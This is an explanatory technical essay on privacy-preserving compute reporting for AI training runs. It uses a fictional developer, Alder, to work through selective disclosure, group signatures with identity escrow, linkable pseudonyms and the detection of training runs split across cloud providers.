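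Once the registrar has verified Alder's owners, Alder can use the credential to prove one fact and keep the rest hidden, which is called selective disclosure. In the EU's digital identity wallets, as He and colleagues describe them, users decide each time which attributes to reveal.

A common method uses the hash functions that can also make pseudonyms:

1. The registrar writes each fact about Alder in a separate field, adds a long random number to each, and hashes them one by one.
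2. It signs the list of hashes, which is unreadable by itself.
3. To prove where its parent is, Alder hands over the signed list, the field "parent's headquarters: United States" and that field's random number.
4. The recipient hashes the field with its number, finds the result in the list and checks the registrar's signature.

Without the random numbers, a recipient could find the country by trying all 200 or so.

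The signed list looks the same every time, so two recipients who compare their copies can tell that they dealt with the same company. Alder could avoid this with a supply of single-use lists. It could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Alder could prove that its parent's country is not on the embargo list without saying which country it is.

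A proof that a company is not on a sanctions list also needs a date, because governments often add names. During a 90-day run, the registrar could screen Alder every week and sign a new statement each time. If a Shanghai company bought Alder in April, Alder could no longer get the statement about its parent.

Suppose Alder's third cloud has its machines in Norway, and the company that supplies the chips wants to know whether it needs a license under the November 2026 rule. Alder is a Delaware company with its headquarters in Ohio. Its parent, Alder Holdings, is also in Ohio and owns 70 percent. A Singapore fund owns the other 30 percent, and a Shanghai businessman owns 80 percent of the fund. His indirect share of Alder is 0.8 × 30 = 24 percent. The outcome depends on which test applies:

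| Rule | Test | Result for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: license | Customer or ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Not met; both are in Ohio |
| November 2026 rule: due diligence | Anyone there has any direct or indirect ownership or control | Met, at 24 percent |
| 2024 cloud proposal: foreign beneficial owner | A foreign individual owns or controls at least 25 percent, or has substantial control | Met only if he controls the fund's 30 percent or Alder itself |
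| Affiliates Rule | Blacklisted parties together own at least 50 percent | Not met, even if he and the fund are on the list |

The last rule, which WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025) describes, is suspended until 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Alder can therefore prove that its ultimate parent is outside the embargoed countries without revealing its name or anything about Shanghai to the chip supplier. That settles the license question but doesn't satisfy the due diligence that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires. If customers could choose which facts to prove, they would choose the flattering ones, so the regulator has to set the questions in advance. No one has tested whether the bureau would accept such a proof.

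All of this depends on the registrar's ownership data. Suppose the owners of Alder Holdings secretly hold their shares for a company in Shanghai. The registrar signs "United States" in good faith, and the chip supplier receives a proof with matching hashes and a valid signature, but the statement it proves is false. The bureau has warned of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data", in a passage quoted by Kharon, which sells screening tools. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, notes that EU privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may also prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that the Affiliates Rule requires.

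Selective disclosure makes such errors harder to find. Reporters could investigate Megaspeed because they knew its name. A chip supplier that sees only a proof about an unnamed customer cannot recognize the customer's owner from something it has read. Independent auditors with access to the names would therefore have to recheck a sample of the registrar's files.

### Who should be the registrar

Alder's three cloud providers could each register it, since they already know it as a customer. This needs no new institution, but Alder would go through the same check three times, and the providers might disagree about which company owns it. They would have to compare customer lists to find out that one provider's customer is a sister company of another's, and rivals are reluctant to do that. Egan and Heim want providers to work together against evasion, and recommend official guidance on what providers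 may share under US antitrust law. A provider also has little reason to scrutinize a customer that is about to pay it $50 million.

A public registrar would keep a single list, which would make duplicates easier to spot, and the law could give it access to tax and ownership records. But a thief would need to break into only one place. Foreign customers would have to disclose their owners' details to another country's government. And if the registrar and the regulator answered to the same minister, that minister could order them to combine their files.

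Several accredited registrars could compete, as the issuers of LEIs do. A global foundation accredits the issuers, companies can apply to any of them, and they check for duplicates before assigning a code. A European developer could then register in Europe to use an American cloud. However, customers who choose and pay their registrar may prefer a lenient one, and a single bad registrar can undermine the rest. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognize websites, and created more than 500 false ones, including one for Google. Browsers accepted the false certificates until browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar.

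Competing registrars would also need a shared index to prevent duplicate registrations. It could hold a keyed hash of each ultimate parent company's registration number, so a second application from the same group would produce a match. Anyone with the key could learn which companies had registered, though not what they had trained.

Making cloud providers liable for the credentials they accept would be one way to keep registrars honest, and banking offers a model. FinCEN proposed in November 2026 to change how often banks must collect details of a business customer's owners, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Banks could rely on third-party sources and would not have to verify a customer again for every new account, but they would remain liable for the result, according to FinCrime Institute's *FinCEN CDD Proposal*. Similar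 liability would give cloud providers a reason to refuse credentials from careless registrars and to report suspected straw customers, whom they are best placed to notice because they deal with the engineers who run the job.

Competition among registrars is most useful when there are millions of applicants. Perhaps 20 companies could pay for a run like Alder's, and one office could spend weeks on each. At a threshold of 10^26, the best choice is probably one public registrar per country, under a different authority from the regulator, with a shared index and mutual recognition of credentials. A threshold of 10^24 would bring in many more customers, so accredited registrars would make more sense.

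## Group signatures and identity escrow

After registering, Alder has a credential and a secret key. It must attach something to each provider's report that assures the regulator that a registered customer is behind the run, without revealing which one. A key-holder must be able to use this attachment later to recover the customer's name. Nobody appears to have published a solution for compute reports, so the version described here for Alder combines published components.

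### From lists of keys to escrowed identities

Chaum and van Heyst's group signatures hide which member signed, but let someone "open" a signature in a dispute to identify the signer. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996) describes a simple way to do this. A trusted party generates a large batch of key pairs, gives each member a different list of secret keys, and publishes all the public keys in random order. Alder would sign each report with a fresh key from its list. The regulator could check the signature against the published keys to confirm that some member had signed, and the trusted party would know which one. But because the trusted party has everyone's secret keys, it could sign a false report as Alder, and Alder would have no way to prove its innocence.

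Much of the later work takes powers away from that trusted party. Kilian and Petrank, in *Identity Escrow* (1998), separated the job of admitting members from the job of identifying them. In one of their examples, the gatekeeper of a parking garage only needs to check that a driver may enter, but if someone commits a murder there, the police have good reason to ask who was inside. The driver shows a certificate from an issuer and leaves the gatekeeper an encrypted identity that only an "escrow agent" can read. For Alder, the registrar is the issuer, the regulator is the gatekeeper and the key-holder is the escrow agent.

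Kilian and Petrank want the gatekeeper to be certain, before it admits anyone, that the escrow agent can recover their identity. They call this guaranteed escrow. They also want the escrow agent to take no part in daily operations, which they call separability. The agent could then keep its key in a bank vault until someone needs it, and would learn nothing about ordinary reports.

They see another safeguard: the escrow agent can do nothing until the gatekeeper hands over a record. In the garage example, the police want the name and the owner has the record, so two organizations have to act. A regulator of AI training would both have the records and want the names, so Alder loses most of this protection and depends on the rules that bind the key-holder.

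### Encrypting Alder's handle

The construction works with remainders. Everyone agrees on a prime number p and a base g, and after each multiplication keeps only the remainder on division by p. Raising g to a secret power is then quick, but if p has about 900 digits, nobody knows a feasible way to work back from the result to the power on an ordinary computer. Alder and the key-holder each have a secret power:

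- Alder's secret key is x. Its public key, U = g^x, serves as its handle, and the registrar records the handle next to Alder's name.
- The key-holder's secret key is y, and it publishes Y = g^y.

For each report, Alder picks a new random number r and encrypts its handle as a pair:

(R, S) = (g^r, U × Y^r)

The factor Y^r hides U. The key-holder can remove it without knowing r, because R^y and Y^r are both g^(ry):

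U = S / R^y

This is ElGamal encryption, a method from the 1980s that Kilian and Petrank use in one of their schemes.

It is easy to follow with small numbers. Take p = 23 and g = 2, whose powers repeat after 11 steps. If Alder's key is x = 5, its handle is 2^5 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. If the key-holder's key is y = 7, it publishes 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13. Alder then encrypts the handle 9 once for each cloud:

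| Report | r | R = 2^r | S = 9 × 13^r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Cloud 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Cloud 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

To unmask the first report, the key-holder computes 8^7, which leaves 12, and then divides 16 by 12. The answer is 9, because 12 × 9 is 108, which leaves 16. The other two pairs also give 9.

The key-holder still has only a number, and has to ask the registrar which company registered it. Kilian and Petrank note that nobody can complete the identification if the issuer refuses to help or no longer exists, but that some users may welcome the extra protection. They also describe a scheme that puts the name in the certificate itself, so that the escrow agent needs no help, but the basic version lets the issuer impersonate anyone. For AI training, it seems better to keep the registrar involved and require it by law to answer, because an improper unmasking would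 then require both the registrar and the key-holder to take part.

### Why Alder cannot escrow rubbish

So far, nothing stops Alder from encrypting a random number or a rival's handle instead of its own. The regulator would see an ordinary pair of numbers and discover the deception only when it tried to unmask the report, perhaps years later.

The remedy is verifiable encryption, in which the sender proves something about the encrypted content without revealing it. Alder has to prove that the pair contains the handle in a credential that the registrar signed, and that it knows the secret key behind that handle. For the first report, with x = 5 and r = 3, the proof runs like this:

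1. Alder picks two random numbers, a = 4 and b = 6, and sends the regulator 2^b, which leaves 18, and 2^a × 13^b, which leaves 4.
2. The regulator replies with a random challenge, c = 2.
3. Alder answers with a + cx = 14 and b + cr = 12. Powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so it can send 3 and 1 instead.
4. The regulator checks that 2^1 equals 18 × 8^2 (both leave 2) and that 2^3 × 13^1 equals 4 × 16^2 (both leave 12).

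The random values a and b mask x and r, so the regulator learns neither x nor r. The same answer, 3, must also satisfy a third equation that depends on the registrar's signature. This requirement ties the encrypted handle to the credential.

Suppose Alder instead encrypts the handle 3, which is 2^8 and belongs to nobody. To pass the check on the pair, it must answer 4 + 2 × 8 = 20, or 9. But the registrar's signature covers x = 5, so the third equation accepts only the answer 3. Alder could pass every check only by guessing the challenge in advance. Its chance of guessing correctly is one in 11 with these numbers, and around one in 10^77 with the 256-bit challenges of a real system.

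Kilian and Petrank's own proofs were much clumsier. In one, the client commits to a list of values, and in each round the gatekeeper picks one of five tests at random. A cheating client might fail only one of the five, so the gatekeeper needs 62 rounds to bring the chance of missing the cheating below one in a million.

Alder can compute the challenge without the regulator by hashing the report together with the numbers from step 1. It cannot steer the hash toward a convenient value. Including the report in the hash also turns the proof into a signature on the report. If anyone later changes 5.0 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^24, the hash changes and the checks fail. Since Alder may dispute the provider's estimate, the law should treat the signature as identifying the customer, not as agreement with the figures.

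Each cloud provider already knows Alder's name so, unlike the garage, it could look up Alder's handle and encrypt it itself. This would be simpler because it requires no proof, but the regulator would have to trust a company that earns $50 million from Alder's run. The proof, though, shows only that somebody with Alder's key signed, not that Alder is using the chips, so the regulator needs both the proof and the provider's check of the credential against its invoice. Alder can make this check easy by giving the provider r, so that the provider can recompute the pair.

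### Tying the conditions to the report

Anyone can disguise an ElGamal pair without changing the handle inside it. For example, multiplying R by 2^3 and S by 13^3 turns Alder's first pair, (8, 16), into (18, 8). A dishonest official who wanted to identify the customer behind a harmless report could disguise its pair this way, put it in the file of a suspicious run, and ask the key-holder to open it.

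The key-holder can defeat this by checking the whole signed report before it opens the pair, since the official cannot produce a new proof without Alder's key. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001), go further and attach the conditions for unmasking to the encrypted identity. In their system, a user obtains a credential once and can then show it any number of times without anyone linking the uses. Each time, the user and the recipient can agree on a text that states when someone may learn the user's identity. The user hashes this text into an extra number that accompanies the encrypted identity. Their key-holder, the "revocation manager", does the same division as in Alder's example only after checking that the text matches the number and that the condition holds.

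The text on Alder's reports might be the trigger suggested earlier, a total above 10^26 that no developer has declared in time. If Parliament or Congress later loosened the rules, an honest key-holder could still see which conditions applied when Alder filed, but a dishonest one could ignore the text because the division needs only the secret key.

*Message-dependent opening*, a later variant of group signatures, enforces part of this mathematically. To identify a signer, the opener needs its own key and a second key, specific to the signed message, from a separate authority called the admitter. A court could act as the admitter and release the key for one report without letting the opener identify the signers of others. But if customers signed only a broad category, such as "training, above 3 × 10^25 operations", one key from the court would let the opener identify everyone who had signed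 those words. The message each customer signs should therefore include a number unique to that report.

### What the definitions guarantee

Early papers argued only informally for the security of group signatures. Kilian and Petrank tell readers to put "Well, it sure looks to us that..." before every informal security claim in their paper. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, 2003) replaced a long list of loosely worded requirements with precise definitions of two, anonymity and traceability, and showed that these imply the rest.

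Their definitions cover a fixed group whose manager hands out all the keys. Bellare, Shi and Zhang (2004), in *Foundations of Group Signatures: The Case of Dynamic Groups*, extended them to groups that members can join later, which a registrar needs. A modern scheme has six operations:

| Operation | Who performs it | What happens for a compute report |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | Registrar, key-holder and customer | Each makes its own secret key |
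| Join | Customer and registrar | The registrar records the handle and signs the credential |
| Sign | Customer | Alder encrypts its handle and adds the proof |
| Verify | Anyone | The regulator checks the proof |
| Open | Key-holder | The key-holder recovers the handle and proves that it did so correctly |
| Judge | Anyone | A court checks the key-holder's proof |

The last operation prevents the key-holder from naming whomever it likes. In the example, the key-holder claims that 8^y leaves 12 and that the handle is therefore 9. It can prove that the same power turns 2 into 13 and 8 into 12, without revealing that this power is 7. Alder's lawyers could check the proof themselves.

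Anonymity means that nobody without the opening key can tell which member signed. In the test by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, an attacker chooses two members and a message, receives one member's signature on it, and guesses which of the two signed. The scheme passes if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than chance. The attacker may have every member's secret key and may learn who made any other signature. So even if all of Alder's rivals helped the regulator, and a thief gave it Alder's own key, the regulator could not tell from the signature which report was Alder's. The definition covers only the signature, though, and details in the report, such as 8,128 chips in Iowa, may still identify Alder.

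Traceability means that every valid signature opens to a member who took part in making it, even if a coalition of members has pooled its keys and stolen the opening key. This guarantees escrow for the regulator, because unmasking any report with a valid signature will lead to a registered customer. That customer may still be a straw customer if the registrar was careless.

Non-frameability means that nobody without Alder's key can produce a signature that opens to Alder. Strong definitions require this even if the registrar and the key-holder conspire. Alder should care about this guarantee most, since an unmasking could lead to fines or a cut-off from computing power. Chen and Pedersen offered members unconditional protection against framing in the 1990s. In newer schemes, the protection usually depends on each member generating its own secret and keeping it from the registrar. If the registrar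 instead issues a finished key, perhaps to spare customers trouble, the member loses this protection.

These definitions have a gap that matters if the key-holder is dishonest. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig built a scheme in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (2025) that satisfies the usual definitions but lets a malicious key-holder make valid signatures that belong to no one who ever joined. A key-holder could use such a scheme to plant reports of large training runs by a customer that doesn't exist, even if the registrar is honest. They add three requirements to close the gap: every valid signature must rest on a certificate from the issuer, making a signature must require the member's signing key, and nobody may accept an opening that names someone who never joined. A government that commissions a scheme should ask for all three.

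### Three reports that nobody can add up

An ordinary group signature hides too much for the regulator to add up a customer's reports. The regulator receives Alder's three reports with the pairs (8, 16), (18, 8) and (6, 4). All three proofs are valid, but it cannot tell whether they came from one customer or three. The key-holder could open every report and add up the totals, but this would unmask everyone in order to find the few above the threshold. Each of Alder's reports therefore also needs a tag that depends on Alder's key and is the same on all three clouds. The tag weakens anonymity somewhat, because anyone who steals Alder's key can recompute it and find Alder's old reports.

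Several variants offer some linking without such a tag. *Fair anonymity for the Tor network* (Diaz, Arroyo and Rodriguez, 2014) notes that in some group signature schemes, opening a signature yields a token that links the member's signatures, rather than a name. Traceable signatures work similarly. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025) describes how the manager releases a tracing key for one suspect, which a trusted party can use to find all of that suspect's signatures while everyone else stays anonymous. Such linking would help only once the regulator suspected one of Alder's reports. It would have no reason to suspect one, because each report looks harmless until someone has added it to the others.

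Traceable signatures also let members prove that a signature is theirs. Alder could use this to claim its three reports when it declares the finished model, without any action by a key-holder. Some related schemes let a user prove that a tag is *not* theirs, which is more dangerous. An official with a list of 20 developers could ask each to disown a suspicious report and see who refuses. The law would have to forbid such requests to stop officials from unmasking customers without a warrant.

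Another variant lets the authorities exclude a member without identifying it. Intel has used a group signature called EPID to let a processor prove that it is genuine without revealing which processor it is. Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2020), in *CACTI*, explain that if a member misbehaves, others can share one of its signatures and then reject that member without opening any signature. A regulator could use this to shut a customer out of every participating cloud while keeping the customer's name secret. This would be a severe penalty for a company that had not had a chance to defend itself, and the company would have to give up its anonymity to appeal.

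Quispe and colleagues' own scheme fits cloud reporting surprisingly well, although they designed it for payments. It lets other people create a pseudonym, or "nickname", for a member. Each member has a public key of three numbers, (u, v, w), in which w is u raised to the member's secret power. Anyone can pick a random r and raise all three to it:

(u, v, w) → (u^r, v^r, w^r)

The new triple looks unrelated to the old one, but the same secret power still links its first and last numbers, and anyone can check that it was derived from a key the issuer certified. A cloud provider could therefore make a nickname for Alder and file a report under it without Alder's cooperation. The provider could not escrow a made-up triple, because it would fail the check.

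But it could use the wrong customer's key, by mistake or on purpose. The scheme's protection against framing covers nicknames the member has signed with, so Alder should still have to sign. Different clouds would also produce different nicknames, so the regulator would still need a tag to add up the portions.

Opening a nickname takes more work than a single division, because the opener decrypts the registered members' tracing keys one after another until one fits the nickname. This would be slow with millions of members but is fast with 20. The opener also ends up with the tracing keys of the other members it tried, and could recognize every nickname that anyone makes for them. A key-holder who identifies one customer might thus become able to follow ten others. Quispe and colleagues leave to future work faster opening, support for several openers, and a way to remove members.

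### Size, speed and quantum computers

Cryptographers spent years trying to make group signatures shorter. In *Short Group Signatures*, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004) wanted a scheme for cars that constantly broadcast their speed and position, which left at most 250 bytes for a signature. Their signatures took 192 bytes, compared with 128 for an ordinary RSA signature of similar strength. Signing takes eight exponentiations, and checking takes six plus one pairing, a slower operation on elliptic curves. The opener does the same kind of division as in Alder's example, but with two secret keys instead of one, and looks up the result in a table.

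That security level, equivalent to 1024-bit RSA, is too low for a new system. The signature has three curve points and six exponents, so it would take 336 bytes on a widely used 381-bit curve, with 48 bytes per point and 32 per exponent. A signed nickname in Quispe and colleagues' scheme has three points and two exponents, or 208 bytes. Nakatsuka and colleagues built a replacement for the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and it could produce and check a proof, including an EPID signature, in less than a quarter of a second. Neither size nor speed is a constraint for Alder, which signs three reports for a 90-day run.

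Quantum computers are a more serious concern. A sufficiently large one could recover the key-holder's secret y from Y = g^y, and anyone with y could open every report ever encrypted to that key. An intruder can copy the reports in 2027 and open them once such a computer exists, even if the originals are deleted after three years. The proofs are less exposed, because someone who learns to forge them in 2040 cannot add a false report to the 2027 records, provided the regulator has kept dated copies.

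Quantum-resistant group signatures exist, but they are much larger than conventional ones. In *Provably Secure Group Signature Schemes from Code-Based Assumptions*, Ezerman, Lee and colleagues (2019) built two schemes from error-correcting codes and tested them in software. For a group of 256 members, a signature in their basic scheme takes about 1.07 megabytes. They estimated 579 megabytes for a leading scheme of the time based on lattices, which are also thought to resist quantum computers. The code-based signatures grow with the group, reaching 294 megabytes for 17 million members, and the researchers had not proved them secure against an attacker who can run the hash function on a quantum computer. By 2022, the best lattice schemes needed roughly 100 kilobytes per signature.

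A megabyte signature is too large for a car to broadcast several times a second, but a cloud provider could easily attach one to a report. A regulator could handle even the signatures from 2019, since there would be at most a few hundred customers, each with a few reports per year. The obstacle is that engineers have far less experience with these schemes than with the older ones. As a stopgap, providers could wrap ElGamal reports in a layer of standard quantum-resistant encryption, and the regulator could store them that way. This would keep a thief from reading the pairs, but the regulator could still read them because it has to remove the outer layer to check the proofs.

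### When a lookup table would do

With only 20 developers, a government may not need this cryptography. An agency could keep a 20-row table matching random tokens to names, and reveal a name when a judge orders it to. Even with encryption, the registrar needs a table to match handle 9 to the name Alder.

Encryption under a single key adds almost no protection against an abusive key-holder, who can use y to open any report in private, just as the holder of the table can look up any token. A government can divide the knowledge between offices in either case. In China's identity system for AI agents, for example, the police ministry knows who people are, and a separate agency knows which agent belongs to which reference number. No mathematical barrier stops a state that compels both, as He and colleagues concede, but they argue that compelling both at least leaves a record at each agency.

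Alder can also protect itself against false reports without advanced cryptography. It could generate an ordinary key pair, register the public key with the agency as its pseudonym, and sign each report with the secret key. This fixes the main flaw in Schneier's scheme but is otherwise the same: the agency never sees the secret key, so it cannot sign as Alder. The agency could still lie about whose pseudonym it is, unless Alder had countersigned the entry when it registered. Alder would use the same pseudonym on all three clouds, so the regulator could add up the portions. Because the key has no mathematical connection to Alder's name, a future quantum computer could not extract the name from an old report.

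The table's main weakness is still that it can be stolen. Encryption helps because a thief with the registrar's list of handles and the encrypted reports would also need the secret key, y. It also lets the regulator confirm that a new pseudonym belongs to a registered customer without asking the agency, which matters if customers change pseudonyms often or register in many countries. Finally, it lets a government divide the secret key among several holders, so that no single office can unmask anyone. For a national scheme with a few dozen customers and an agency they trust, a well-guarded table and ordinary signatures would be a more sensible start.

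## Linking one customer's reports across cloud providers

Alder's three reports cover 5 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, which together exceed 10^26. The regulator can see this only if the reports contain a matching detail that links them to the same customer.

Splitting a run across clouds to avoid a report is called compute structuring. The term comes from banking, where customers sometimes break up a large transaction so that the bank doesn't have to report it. A developer may also split a run for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips at any one cloud.

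### How Seferis and Fist would find a split run

Seferis and Fist presented a detection method at the AAAI conference in 2026. It relies on the small number of capable providers, fewer than ten, and on KYC checks, which let each provider identify the customer running each job. Providers would also record each job's hardware, duration, energy use and network traffic, which Heim and colleagues consider feasible. The providers would share information about large jobs, labelled with customer identifiers, with each other or with a central body.

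Seferis and Fist aim to delay evaders rather than make evasion impossible. They assume that developers want a finished model within about 18 months, so they try to make a hidden model take three years or more, by which time it would be out of date.

A developer could try to hide a run in three ways: as a series of jobs that each continue from the last one's saved weights, as simultaneous jobs that exchange updates, or as some other kind of work, such as a climate simulation. To deal with disguises, they first sort jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines:

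| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Training | The customer declares it as training, or all three measurements reach their thresholds |
| Potentially training | One or two measurements reach their thresholds |
| Non-training | None does |

They accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, so there would be few to inspect. They also argue that a company can disguise a training run only by adding activity. Alder could add fake internet traffic to look like a chatbot service, but its job would still need the same operations and fast connections.

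They suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, although the legal threshold in their example is 10^26, because several small jobs may belong to one large run. This is a good choice given their assumption that there are fewer than ten providers. Suppose each provider adds up a customer's jobs before applying the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25, Alder could stay just below it on each of eight clouds and do the remaining 4 × 10^25 operations on a ninth, and the regulator would see only the operations on the ninth. With a threshold of 10^24, staying just below it on eight clouds would hide less than 8 × 10^24 operations, and the regulator would still see more than 1.12 × 10^26.

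The second algorithm does the adding:

1. Take one customer's identifier and collect all its jobs that are or may be training.
2. For every period between the first job's start and the last job's end, add up the jobs that ran one after another.
3. Add up the jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Combine the two kinds of job and add again.
5. Mark the customer for inspection if any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the operations per second exceed a limit.

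Alder's run would reach 1.2 × 10^26 in step 3. To get that total, the regulator has to know how much data moved between the clouds, so the report form would need a field for it.

The speed limit in step 5 would catch Alder even without a common identifier. Seferis and Fist want the limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1,300 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, and Alder's smallest portion uses 4,900. But taken literally, the rule would also flag a customer who rents 1,400 chips for a single day, for about $95,000. A regulator that found this too broad would have to rely on totals.

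Totals also produce false alarms. The algorithm doesn't check whether one job continues another, so a developer that trains four unrelated models in a row, each with 3 × 10^25 operations, also reaches a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The regulator could send its questions through the cloud provider, which knows the customer, before it asks anyone to unmask a pseudonym.

Seferis and Fist present arguments for their method but did not test either algorithm on a provider's records. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. They concede that the method fails if developers learn to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently, with little or no data passing between them, and that many small parts would be even harder to detect. Ansari calls distributed training one of the main threats to compute-based regulation and reports that software recognizes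 training less accurately when a developer spreads it over several providers.

A regulator with a common identifier could close much of this gap by adding up all of a customer's simultaneous jobs, whether or not they exchange data. This would flag more companies that train several separate models, but Alder could no longer avoid being flagged by reducing the traffic between its clouds. Both versions depend on the customer's identifier, but Seferis and Fist do not explain how competing providers would all arrive at the same one.

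### A tag made from the customer's secret

The EU's planned digital identity wallet needs pseudonyms that let a website recognize a returning user without learning who it is. Two websites should not be able to match their users. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, propose hashing the website's name, which they call the scope, and combining the result with a secret that belongs to the user. Compute reports would need the same calculation with one scope for all the clouds:

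N = H(scope)^x

Here x is the secret key in Alder's credential and N is the tag. If each cloud used its own name as the scope, as websites do, Alder would have three tags that nobody could match to one another.

Suppose the regulator sets the scope "large training runs, 2027–2029". In the small number system used earlier, with remainders on division by 23, let this text hash to 4. Alder's key is 5, and 4^5 is 1,024, which leaves 12. Alder's reports now match:

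| Report | Encrypted handle | Tag | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud 1 | (8, 16) | 12 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Cloud 2 | (18, 8) | 12 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Cloud 3 | (6, 4) | 12 | 3 × 10^25 |

A company whose key is 8 would have the tag 9. If the scope for 2030–2032 hashes to 18, Alder's tag changes to 3. With numbers of realistic size, nobody without Alder's key could tell that the old and new tags belong to the same company.

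Alder must also prove that it made the tag with the key in its credential, or it could invent a new tag for every cloud. This adds one equation to the proof that Alder already attaches to its encrypted handle. In that proof, Alder picked the random number 4, received the challenge 2 and answered 3. It now also sends 4^4, which leaves a remainder of 3, and the regulator checks that 4^3 equals 3 × 12^2 (both leave 18). Because the same answer must fit the handle, the tag and the registrar's signature, all three must contain the same key.

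*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) applies almost this combination to federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each submission carries a tag, an encrypted handle and a proof that both come from the secret in the member's credential. The scope changes every round, so the organizers can detect a member who submits twice in one round but cannot link a member's submissions across rounds. A submission took about 2 milliseconds to create and 3 to check.

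They also require the hash to produce a number without revealing which power of the base g it is, which is easy to get wrong. In the small example, 4 is obviously 2^2. The registrar, which knows that Alder's handle is 9, could therefore square 9, get 12 and recognize Alder's reports without any key-holder's help. A suitable hash function and large numbers prevent this.

The cloud providers are a more likely source of leaks. Cloud 1 knows Alder by name, and if it sees the tag 12, it can find Alder's other reports in a stolen copy of the regulator's database. Alder should encrypt the tag so that only the regulator can read it. Cloud 1 can still check the encrypted handle against its own customer, and the regulator can check that the tag belongs to that handle.

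The main weakness is still that anyone who steals Alder's secret could link its tags from every scope it has ever used. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that a future quantum computer could also link old tags.

Links also have to be planned in advance, because signatures made under different scopes stay separate. *Group Signatures with User-Controlled and Sequential Linkability*, by Diaz and Lehmann, describes a scheme in which only the signer can link signatures later. Their software links about 100 signatures in 40 milliseconds. In an extended version, a signer who was honest when signing can also prove that it has left none out. When Alder declares its model, it could use this proof to show that the declaration covers every report it signed between March and May.

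### Pseudonyms from a service that cannot read them

Instead of relying on Alder's secret, the clouds could get its pseudonym from a central service. A keyed hash would give them all the same result, but the service would learn about whom each cloud was asking. An oblivious pseudorandom function avoids this: one party supplies the input, the other supplies the key, and neither learns the other's part. *OrionLink* (2026), a design for logging in to websites, uses a three-step version that would work like this for Alder:

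1. Cloud 1 hashes Alder's registration number, which gives 3. It picks a random number, 4, and sends the service 3^4, which leaves 12.
2. The service raises 12 to its secret key, 6, and returns the result, 9.
3. Cloud 1 undoes its random number by raising 9 to the power 1/4. Powers repeat after 11 steps and 4 × 3 is 12, so 1/4 is the same as 3 here, and 9^3 leaves 16.

The pseudonym, 16, is the hash raised to the service's key. If Cloud 2 picked 5 as its random number, it would send 13 and receive 6, but it would also end up with 16.

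In this form, a cloud provider can request the pseudonym of any company. It could work through the business register and list every company's pseudonym, and the service couldn't detect this. The service could limit each provider to a few dozen requests a year, but that would be enough to cover the likely developers.

*ScrambleDB* (Lehmann, 2019) solves this by sending the answer to a party other than the one that asked. Lehmann wanted to collect data from many sources that do not trust each other enough to share a key. In Alder's case, the cloud would encrypt the hashed registration number for the regulator, and the service would apply its key to the encrypted number and send the result to the regulator, which alone could decrypt it. The cloud would know Alder's name but not its pseudonym, the regulator would know the pseudonym but not the name, and the service would know neither.

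Camenisch and Lehmann (2017), in *Privacy for Distributed Databases via (Un)linkable Pseudonyms*, a revised version of a 2015 paper, start from databases that each have their own pseudonym for the same person, such as those of a hospital and an insurer. A central converter translates between them. It has a secret number for each database, and translates an encrypted pseudonym by raising it to the ratio of two of these numbers:

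regulator's pseudonym = (cloud's pseudonym)^(regulator's number ÷ cloud's number)

Each cloud could therefore use a different pseudonym for Alder, and the converter would translate all three into the same one before they reached the regulator. Earlier converters had to be fully trustworthy, because they could learn from the requests and return false translations. Lehmann points out that the converter in the 2015 version translates pseudonyms without seeing them, but still sees the person's identifier when it issues a pseudonym. A later scheme hides the identifier too.

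A converter can also limit how long links last. In Garms and Lehmann's *Group Signatures with Selective Linkability*, signatures cannot be linked until the data collector submits a batch to the converter. The converter then gives all signatures by one member the same pseudonym, using a new random number for each batch, so a member's pseudonym changes from batch to batch. This would do little to limit links between compute reports. To find runs that last for months, the regulator would have to submit many of the same reports in more than one batch. Garms and Lehmann acknowledge that a collector can recognize any unique message in the output, and a report of 8,128 chips in Iowa from 1 March to 29 May is probably unique, so the regulator could use the repeated reports to link the batches.

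Because the service cannot read the requests it receives, it cannot detect a false one. If Cloud 3 entered another company's number, Alder's total would drop to 9 × 10^25 and the other company's would rise. Lehmann proves the full security of *ScrambleDB* only against parties who follow the protocol, and an evasive developer's cloud may not follow it. The cloud could attach a proof based on Alder's credential, but then it might as well attach Alder's tag, which would make the service unnecessary.

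### Adding up figures without collecting reports

Cloud providers could instead add up each customer's compute among themselves and tell the regulator only about customers whose total exceeds 10^26 operations. No such system appears to exist for compute, but the cryptographic methods needed to build one do.

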